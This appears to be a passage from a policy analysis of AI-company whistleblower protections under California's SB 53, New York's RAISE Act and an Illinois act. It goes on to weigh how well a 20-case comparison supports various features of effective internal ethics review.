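Suppose a safety researcher in California believes her company is about to release a model that has reached a danger threshold, without the safeguards the company promised. Before SB 53, she could complain only that the company was breaking its promise. Now the release would also be illegal, and she could report it to the state's attorney general with legal protection against retaliation.

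She could also report the problem anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company would then have to update her every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. This would make it harder for a manager to keep the problem from them.

If the company punished her, she could sue, and she could recover her lawyers' fees if she won, according to SB 53's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law also shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. This could matter a great deal when a company gives an unrelated reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did with Ryan Beiermeister. Almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

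But SB 53 would probably not have helped Beiermeister, who objected to plans involving erotica and child safety. If the company has broken no law, the act protects only warnings about catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could, in one of a few listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Of the 20 cases in the table, only Astra clearly involved a danger of that size.

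SB 53 has other gaps. It protects such a warning only if it comes from staff responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The institute notes that contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. The law protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not leaks to journalists, which made several of the overruled cases public.

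New York's RAISE Act does not address whistleblowers (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*). AI staff in New York may still have broader protection than those in California. New York's general whistleblower law covers workers who reasonably believe that their employer is endangering public health and safety (Caffera, 2021, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*). It also covers independent contractors, according to a senator quoted in Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*.

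Illinois copied much of California's whistleblower section. It also became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for following the rules, and the company must publish the report, with redactions. This resembles the old federal requirement that a contractor's affirmative action officer have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". An auditor could publicly report that a company's head of safety had a title but no real authority.

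The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the findings. The Illinois act also sets no fine for retaliation and creates no right to sue, so a dismissed employee would presumably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

None of the three laws lets safety staff refuse a launch. They make ignoring staff riskier, but fines alone probably don't add much risk. At the rate OpenAI had reached by August 2026, $1 million is about 13 minutes of revenue. Companies can still weaken their frameworks, although the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to publish any material change and justify it within 30 days. The laws may reach fewer companies than their supporters hoped, since in January 2026 the institute could identify only OpenAI as a large developer under SB 53.

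Federal rules may soon go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would give the power to block dangerous models to a government regulator, not to a company's own staff.

### Why "predicted" is too strong a word

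A comparison of eight features across 20 cases is weak evidence that the power to refuse predicted success, especially since the features often occur together. Six of the seven cases with the power to refuse also involved reviewers separate from the product's managers, so only Google Cloud's refusal helps to tell the two features apart.

Selective publicity is a bigger problem. Companies like to announce their reviewers' refusals, but the public mostly hears about advisers when their defeats leak, because their successes stay private. This alone could make the power to refuse look effective.

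The pattern could easily reverse if there were nine unreported cases in which executives overrode reviewers who had formally refused a plan.

| | Known cases only | With nine unseen defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Could refuse | 7 of 7 succeeded (100%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Could only advise | 6 of 13 succeeded (46%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

Advisers would then look slightly more successful than reviewers with formal power. There is no evidence that these nine defeats happened, but outsiders would probably not know if they had. Nine is only about 2 per cent of the sensitive uses that Microsoft's reviewers alone handled in the year to June 2026.

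The pattern for cost is harder to reverse because the gap is so wide. Reversing it would take at least 13 unseen cases, such as seven expensive requests that succeeded quietly and six cheap ones that failed. That is also possible, since ethicists rarely tell journalists about minor arguments they lose.

### How well the evidence supports each feature

| Rank | Feature | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
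| 1 | Low cost, or a match with the employer's interest | Fairly good | People judge the cost after the decision |
| 2 | Power to refuse | Moderate | Companies choose which refusals to publicise |
| 3 | Force of law | Moderate if someone enforces it, weak otherwise | The best evidence comes from diversity programmes |
| 4 | Outside pressure | Weak to moderate | It may work without an ethicist |
| 5 | Automatic review | Good for getting ethicists consulted, weak for changing outcomes | The one randomised test found no effect |
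| 6 | Early timing | Weak | Early plans are also cheaper to change |
| 7 | Separate reporting line | Very weak | The advantage nearly disappears among ethicists who can only advise |
| 8 | Job protection | Very weak | Its main benefit may be objections that people would otherwise never raise |

Putting someone in charge would rank near the top if the diversity results carry over to ethics. The features at the bottom may still be worth having, because they rank low only for lack of good evidence.
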